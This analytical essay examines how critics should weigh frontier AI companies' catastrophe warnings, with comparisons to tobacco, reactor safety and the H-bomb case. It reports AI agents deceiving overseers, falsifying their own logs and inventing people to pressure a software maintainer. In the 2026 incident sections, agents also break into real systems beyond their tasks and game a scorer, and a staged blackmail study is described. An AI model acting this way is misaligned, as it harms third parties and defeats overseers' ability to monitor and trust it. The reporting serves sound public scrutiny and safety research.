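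Two American surgeons published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a landmark article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, then convinced the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies to fund science rather than shun it, and in 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, they wanted to create controversy by amplifying the scientists who doubted the link.

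The tobacco industry also paid researchers and founded its own organisations and journals, according to Smith and McDaniel (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*. Outsiders could document much of this only after someone leaked a few thousand internal documents in 1994 and a legal settlement began releasing millions more in 1998. The documents showed that the companies had known their products were addictive and caused cancer. *The science of spin* calls the method "manufactured doubt" and lists makers of DDT, asbestos and opioids among its users.

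### What AI leaders have said

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2023) in July of that year that the risk of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that on 17 September 2025 he repeated an earlier estimate of a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and saw a 75 percent chance of them going very well. He was answering a question about "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, but his words could also cover disasters that most people survive. The number is a personal judgement, and nobody can check it the way they could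 check a lung cancer rate.

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with the support of more than 100 other companies. The companies warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and could hit hospitals and water treatment plants. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers the month before, and Hugging Face also signed, as Fox Business reported. The signatories asked governments to fund cyber defence, and frontier developers to give defenders access to models, training and "significant funding". They did not name a sum or ask for binding rules on developers.

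The warnings grew starker in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

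In October, Anthropic put similar warnings in the prospectus for its share sale. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Four readings of the warnings

Some observers take the warnings as sincere, which would make the companies partial allies of their critics. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) asked readers to consider whether the people issuing the warnings might be right, and counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing"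 AI development. Jack Clark, one of those co-founders, later put the number at about 1,337.

Others think the warnings are a sales pitch, because they imply that the product is extremely powerful. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the 2023 statement "a form of bluffing", though he thought most of the signatories meant well (Popular Science, *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*). The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe talk of doom as an especially clever kind of hype (Horgan, *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*). The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence.

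Critics also complain that the warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes and lead politicians towards rules the companies like. Bender worries more about immediate risks than about harm to humanity as a whole, according to the UW Tech Policy Lab. The LPE Project, a network of law and political economy scholars, published an article arguing that the real threat is a financial bubble. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei of using fear to keep AI in Anthropic's hands, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

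Campaigners for regulation treat the warnings as admissions that should bind the companies. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argued in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, a response to the August letter, that a threat serious enough to need urgent government action also needs binding rules and independent oversight of the companies that create it. Senator Bernie Sanders drew on the same admissions when he announced a bill to pause AI development.

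These readings can overlap. An executive can sincerely fear AI, benefit from the attention and prefer rules that a rival would find harder to meet. Branch's argument does not depend on what the executives privately believe.

The charge that AI companies exaggerate the dangers is now much weaker for hacking. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. People can find these incidents alarming without accepting a 25 percent chance of doom, and the incidents don't establish whether extinction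 is likely.

The resignations are decent evidence of sincerity, because people rarely leave such well-paid jobs to help sell their employer's product. Hubinger's admission would also be an odd advertisement weeks before a share sale. Both are better evidence about researchers than about the executives who decide what to release. The executives' sincerity is easier to judge from what their companies do.

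### Lobbying on rules and bills

A company can sincerely fear AI and still keep building it. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said commercial pressure was one reason developers continue, and a company that stopped alone might lose its place to a less careful rival. But that risk doesn't justify opposing a law that binds the rivals too, so a company's position on binding rules is a fairer test of its warnings than whether it stops work by itself.

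Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the proposals of five companies. Microsoft's dates from 2023.

| Company | What should happen before a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, with random assignment as one safeguard |
| OpenAI | The existing US testing centre becomes the government's main tester; no position on blocking | Independent audits, required by state law |
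| Google | The developer certifies its own model to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether the company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | A new regulator licenses the model | Testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review; developers share partly trained models and staff with the government during training | None mentioned |

The companies' proposals differ more than they probably would if the warnings were a joint campaign for convenient rules. Anthropic's position fits its warnings best, since the agency it proposes could block Anthropic's own products. OpenAI's and Google's proposals are weaker than their warnings suggest. Meta's opposition to a review is at least consistent with Mark Zuckerberg's argument that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month".

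But even strict rules can favour the company that proposes them. Large developers can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, and some competitors have objected to recent calls for regulation. When a draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October, the company faced a backlash despite its reputation for promoting safety (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

The record on particular bills is also mixed. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan Senate talks on AI legislation in September. Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). The Washington Examiner reported that industry,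 labour and civil society groups all opposed a bipartisan House draft in June. A company's opposition to one bill therefore doesn't prove that it wants no rules.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Their total was almost as much as METR spent on all its work in 2025. Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

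Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. That is an overstatement, since POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. The totals show how much access the companies are buying, but not what they use it to ask for.

### Pauses and safety budgets

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments in the summer, according to PBS. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. These were real sacrifices, but both pauses were short and came only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI published Astra's system card only a week after the August letter, despite rating the model at its highest level of cybersecurity risk.

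Safety spending would be a useful test if outsiders could define what counts. Training a model not to deceive its users makes it both safer and a better product, so a company could reasonably count the work as safety or as ordinary development. An easier check would be for a watchdog to ask each frontier developer that signed the August letter how much money, staff time and model access it has since given to hospitals and water utilities.

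That would also test Branch's complaint, reported by Common Dreams, that the signatories' plan would further enrich Silicon Valley. The letter recommends that defenders use AI with strong hacking skills, and several signatories sell such AI. Branch will have a good case if the help turns out to be mostly discounts on the signatories' own products.

### What is left to expose

The Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 internal memo on emergency cooling was valuable to the Union of Concerned Scientists because it contradicted the agency's public confidence. Hubinger made a comparable admission about superintelligence on social media, so critics did not have to uncover it.

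AI companies already warn of catastrophe in public, so outsiders gain little by proving that they worry about it in private. The 1971 memorandum concerned one safety system in reactors that were already running, and critics could use it to attack a particular rule. A general warning about extinction doesn't identify a faulty safeguard or an unsafe release. Critics still have to find those, and the companies keep much of the evidence private.

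The warnings are more useful as a standard for judging what the companies do. The Midas Project judged OpenAI against its own frameworks when it noticed that the promised risk tiers were missing. A critic can quote Anthropic's statement to investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", then ask why the company released the next model anyway. Lawyers can try to use such statements in court.

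But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so they have a reason to include everything. A list that covers almost every possible disaster may protect the company better than it informs the public. Anthropic's list is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

### When critics and companies mix

Tobacco critics learned to distrust cooperation with the industry. In the 1980s, British tobacco companies had voluntary agreements on labels and marketing. A 1989 planning document written for one large company showed that the industry knew these agreements didn't work, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. The companies promoted them anyway, to head off binding rules and gain access to governments. To fight regulation, they also ran programmes to prevent youth smoking,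 often with governments. Those programmes either had no effect on youth smoking or increased it.

Nobody has published documents from an AI company comparable to the tobacco papers. Their absence is only weak evidence of good faith, because the tobacco papers took decades to come out. It still makes sense to judge each partnership by what it changes, as critics could have judged the tobacco industry's youth programmes by smoking rates.

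People, ideas and money already move between AI companies and their critics. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, then founded the research centre that METR grew out of. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, while warning that building superintelligence without better alignment would probably lead to permanent loss of control. As a director, he can see private information and vote on decisions that METR can only comment on. But directors normally have to keep company information confidential, so he may be less able to tell the public what he finds.

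Critics can be co-opted without anyone being dishonest. They may soften a report because they like the people they are criticising, need access to the next model or hope to work at the company later. Anthropic's matched employee donations could increase this pressure if they reach many small groups. Publishing donors and past employers would let readers judge the risk. It would also help to have some watchdogs that refuse the companies' money, as METR does, and others that don't need the companies' cooperation.

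### Does the public stop listening?

Outsiders who warn of extinction now sound a lot like Anthropic, so people who distrust the company may dismiss their warnings too. Many people called Hubinger's post a public relations mistake or "fear marketing".

But the response to Coxon suggests that people still pay attention to these warnings, even though they are familiar. His resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 and about one million for one by Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February 2026. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

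Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference. Americans had turned against data centres earlier in 2026, and 77 percent of respondents in one survey worried about higher electricity prices. If this is right, anger about present harms helped the warning about extinction spread, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such warnings draw attention away from present harms. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true and false claims equally well, so Coxon's huge audience doesn't make his warning more credible than Leike's.

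Coxon also had an advantage most outside watchdogs lack, because he had just worked at the company he was criticising. A campaign group that repeats his warning can't expect the same attention, and will probably do better with specific findings that the companies have not announced.

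## What counts as evidence for a harm that has not happened?

Specific findings are easiest to make about harm that has already occurred. In 1951 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked British doctors how much they smoked, then recorded what those doctors died of. Their first results, in *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits* (1954), included 36 lung cancer deaths among men aged 35 and over. All 36 had smoked, and heavy smokers died of the disease more than twice as often as light smokers. Tobacco companies could dispute what caused these deaths but not that they had happened.

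When the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the reactor cooling rules, it had no deaths to cite. Both it and the Atomic Energy Commission were arguing about accidents that might happen. Critics of frontier AI are in the same position on the harm they fear most, a lasting loss of human control over AI, but they can now cite real events for some smaller harms.

### Calculating the odds of a meltdown

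In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a calculation of how likely a serious reactor accident was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in October 1975. Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its report number.

Rasmussen's team drew event trees. Each tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at every safety system that could work or fail. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of running a reactor, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that path to a melted core has a probability of one in a million per year. If the building around the reactor also fails to contain the radiation one time in ten, the probability of a large release is one in 10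 million per year.

The team found the probability at each branch by working backwards from a system's failure to the faulty valves, pumps, switches or operator errors that could cause it. Industry had records of how often many of these parts failed. The team added up all the paths and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

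Critics had several objections:

- Multiplying assumes that failures are independent. If two pumps each fail one time in 100, both should fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables both pumps, they fail together about one time in 1,000. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and it disabled many safety systems at once.
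- An event tree contains only the accidents that its authors thought of, and the study left out sabotage.
- The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 100.
- A review group from the American Physical Society found that the 1974 draft had greatly underestimated deaths from later cancers. The final version raised the figure.

In 1978 an NRC-appointed panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

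Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The chance of a core melt in that time was about 2 percent by the study's main estimate and about 11 percent by its upper estimate. One accident can't disprove either number, but it makes the main estimate look too low.

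Both sides could claim support from the accident at Three Mile Island. Critics had been right that official confidence was excessive. But the study had found that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the large pipe break that the AEC's hearings had focused on, and the accident roughly followed that pattern. The NRC then used the method much more, mainly to find weak points in plants.

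Nobody can yet draw a comparable tree for an AI catastrophe with believable probabilities on its branches. Engineers have long records of how pumps fail, but none for a new AI model. Also, unlike a pump, an AI agent that gets past one safety system may use what it has learned to get past another.

### What a clean record can show

A simpler argument for safety is that no AI catastrophe has happened so far. How reassuring that is depends on how many chances there have been for one.

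Suppose each new generation of models has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe. The probability that n generations pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean record is unlikely, so the record sets a ceiling on p. Statisticians often put the ceiling at the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

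| Safe generations in a row | Highest risk per generation that fits the record | Time needed at one generation every 75 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 15% (14% by the exact formula) | 4 years |
| 100 | 3% | 21 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | More than 600 years |

A record of 20 safe generations is consistent with zero risk, but also with a risk that no regulator would accept in a reactor.

Even this calculation is too generous, because it assumes that every generation is equally risky. Developers build each generation to do more than the last, so 20 safe generations of weaker models are weak evidence that a stronger one is safe. In July 2026, for example, agents that AISI was testing used their internet access against real people. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), did not revisit that judgement quickly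 enough as models improved.

A record can also look clean because nobody has checked it properly. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026, and Anthropic found out only in August.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented incident is the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July. The agents' task came from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

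Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the answers anyway, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Others refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical".

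The agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, and an internal team noticed such messages in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and the agents were soon communicating again. The company discovered the full extent of what had happened only after another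 alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests, so an event tree for this test that gave the monitor a small chance of failure would have been badly wrong. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The three models behaved differently:

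- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
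- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it realised that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The January incident came to light while Anthropic was collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

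In AISI's tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters, so the agents had not escaped.

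Irregular, the firm that built the environments in Anthropic's cases, also ran the misconfigured test from which Meta's model broke into another company's service, according to Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

OpenAI strengthened its test environments after July, but an internal research model escaped again on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the earlier fixes as insufficient. Days later, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. An incident may be anything from a blocked attempt to a serious attack, so this number is not a count of break-ins.

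### Faulty tests or dangerous models?

Experts who spoke to Axios for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Anthropic likewise considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

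There is good evidence for this view. When OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product, the models became less likely to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But poor test environments better explain how the agents reached real systems than what they did there. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company, and nobody at AISI had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

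The incidents prove that current agents can attack strangers without a human telling them to, but they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic found such attacks in about one run in 23,500 and AISI in one in 12, because they tested different models under different conditions. Even within AISI's test, Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. By the 3/n rule, zero in 44 runs still allows a rate of up to 7 percent.

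The evidence also has gaps. OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could examine and had the right to redact non-public information, though the researchers reported no important undisclosed redactions. They relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7 percent of these, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications the researchers saw were small, but investigators of a future incident may not be able to trust the logs.

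### Tests, forecasts and theory

Capability tests show what a model can do, which is useful because a model that can't break into a network poses little danger of doing so. They can also justify precautions before any harm occurs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence of Astra's hacking ability and the July attack as reasons for a two-week pause in some training.

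A high score doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Tests can also miss problems, even when a model scores well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a long-running model that earlier tests had not caught and that appeared only when staff used it.

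Researchers also stage scenarios to see what a model would do if it had the chance. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and many models tried to blackmail him. In one version, Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 percent of cases when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent when it stated that it was a test. A staged scenario can show that a behaviour is possible, but the rate depends on how the researchers set up the scenario and whether the model treats it as real.

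Good behaviour in such a scenario is also hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests of the AISI incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

Forecasters combine all this evidence into a single probability, but their estimates differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among forecasters with excellent records on other questions was 0.38 percent, and nobody can check either estimate in time for the result to be useful.

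Shorter forecasts are easier to check. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra predicted in late August that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. That prediction should be testable by March 2027. She also considers the July attack more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to an AI takeover, but this is a personal judgement, with no past takeover to compare it against.

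Theory can identify dangers before anyone observes them, but it can't establish how likely they are. Long before current models existed, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that an agent with almost any goal would benefit from acquiring resources and resisting interference. In July some agents started collecting access and passwords for the group's general use, which fits the argument. But as one reader of Cotra's post suggested, the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their tasks.

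### How much evidence should come before rules?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can make governments neglect serious risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay action. Research also captures familiar, easily measured harms better than unprecedented ones, and AI companies control much of the relevant data. The paper therefore argues that governments should start with rules that produce evidence, and it lists 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

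The Hugging Face attack is a strong example for them. The warning signs from May and June were inside OpenAI, so outsiders could not have used them to argue for a rule. California's reporting law did not cover the attack even afterwards, largely because nobody had been hurt. If a law requires disclosure only after someone is hurt, the public may not learn of a danger until after the near misses that could have warned it.

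The best-known case for restraint is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero, and they don't think estimates of such risks can justify drastic policies. Limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies, for instance, would concentrate power and could leave society more fragile. They prefer policies that help society absorb shocks from many possible causes.

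Their argument is strongest against costly restrictions that would be hard to reverse. The incidents partly support it, since ordinary security measures would probably have prevented most of them. But slow adoption offered no protection in July, because the models did their damage from inside a developer's test environment, before any customer had used the main model.

The two sides disagree less about modest rules. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that policy should both follow evidence and help generate it. It favours testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers. Narayanan is a co-author, and *AI as Normal Technology* also supports measures that reduce uncertainty.

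The remaining dispute is over who has to prove their case when the evidence is incomplete. In the older cases, the law put much of this burden on reactor owners and pesticide makers. For frontier AI in the United States, it falls mostly on critics, who have to persuade a legislature to act or meet a court's tests for future injury.

A sensible standard of evidence would depend on what a rule costs and how easily a government could undo it. Requirements to monitor agents in tests, isolate them properly and report break-ins cost little compared with what developers spend, and OpenAI adopted several such measures itself after July. The incidents of 2026 are easily enough evidence for these requirements, so a company that objects should have to explain why. Rep. Lieu's office reported in August that lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

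Halting frontier development altogether would need a stronger case than the incidents alone provide. Supporters of a halt answer that an AI catastrophe might be impossible to reverse, so waiting for conclusive evidence could mean waiting too long. After Three Mile Island, regulators could correct their mistakes because the containment building held and they had time to learn from the accident. Cotra doubts that there will necessarily be another AI warning as clear as July's, since future agents could be better at hiding what they do. People who share that doubt will accept weaker evidence for strict rules than people who expect failures to stay visible and small.

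## What must critics leave unpublished?

The most convincing evidence that an AI model can help cause a disaster is a record of the help it gives. Suppose an evaluator gets a model to guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. The full transcript would persuade most biologists, but it would also give attackers instructions. If the evaluator publishes only the claim that the model gave dangerous help, attackers learn little, but the developer can reply that nobody has seen the evidence.

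Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher listed more than twenty types. Five matter most here:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea. Merely learning that something is possible can set a capable person to work on it.
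- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. Attackers have countless options, and a warning about the worst one shortens their search.
- An enemy hazard arises when information makes an adversary stronger.
- An intellectual property hazard arises when a rival firm obtains a company's secrets.

A critic who deletes the details from a report removes the data hazard but may leave the idea and attention hazards. Bostrom points out that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. One of his examples is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

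### Reactors and the hydrogen bomb

Reactor critics hardly faced this problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists could publish its whole technical case against the emergency cooling rules. Knowing that cooling water might not reach the core would have been little use to a saboteur, who would still have had to get into a guarded plant and break a large pipe.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government sued to stop publication.

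*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) depended on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats facts about nuclear weapon design as "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone works them out, even a private citizen using public sources. In March, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was no do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. Blocking the article by mistake would seriously infringe press freedom, but allowing it by mistake could lead to nuclear war.

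The order lasted about six months. On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No appeals court decided whether the ban was constitutional, so the case is a weak precedent for either side. The lawsuit also created an attention hazard, because it revealed that Morland had got something important right.

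Warren thought the public could debate nuclear weapons without knowing how to build one. That was reasonable, since nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs worked. Critics of AI have a harder task, because people do doubt that a model can help make a biological weapon, and the dangerous details are the best evidence that it can.

### What evaluators publish about biology

Evaluators usually publish scores and keep the questions private. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8 percent right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to suit their specialities. The team published these scores but not the full set of questions.

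Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data, but it prevents readers from judging whether the questions cover the steps that actually stop people from making a weapon. Readers who doubt that a high score means real danger have to trust the evaluators on that point.

### Software flaws and Claude Mythos

Software security has an older routine for dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, describes the company's version:

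1. A person or an AI model finds a possible flaw. Someone else reproduces it and judges how serious it is.
2. The finder checks whether a fix already exists, then privately sends a detailed report to the people who maintain the software.
3. The maintainers write and release a fix, and users install it.
4. The finder publishes the details, by convention 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after the fix if that comes sooner.

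The deadline gives outsiders a lever. A company that ignores a private report knows that the flaw will become public anyway.

Anthropic began using this routine on a large scale in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before similar models became common.

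For many flaws without a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the document, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text has not changed. The hash can prove that Anthropic had written the document by April, but not that its contents were true.

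Outside checks did more to test the company's claims. By 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Six security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of them. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. If the rest were similar, the model's count was about 60 percent too high. Thousands of the flaws would still be serious. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

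Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That month Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards, so defenders had a head start of about two months. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI also planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

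Coordinated disclosure works because someone can fix the flaw. It suits jailbreaks, which a developer can often block within days, but it works much less well for biological hazards. Human bodies can't be patched like software, so some details may never become safe to publish.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, is also slow to repair, because much of the internet has to switch to new methods. Anthropic has published some of its work on cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks, neither of which affected systems in use.

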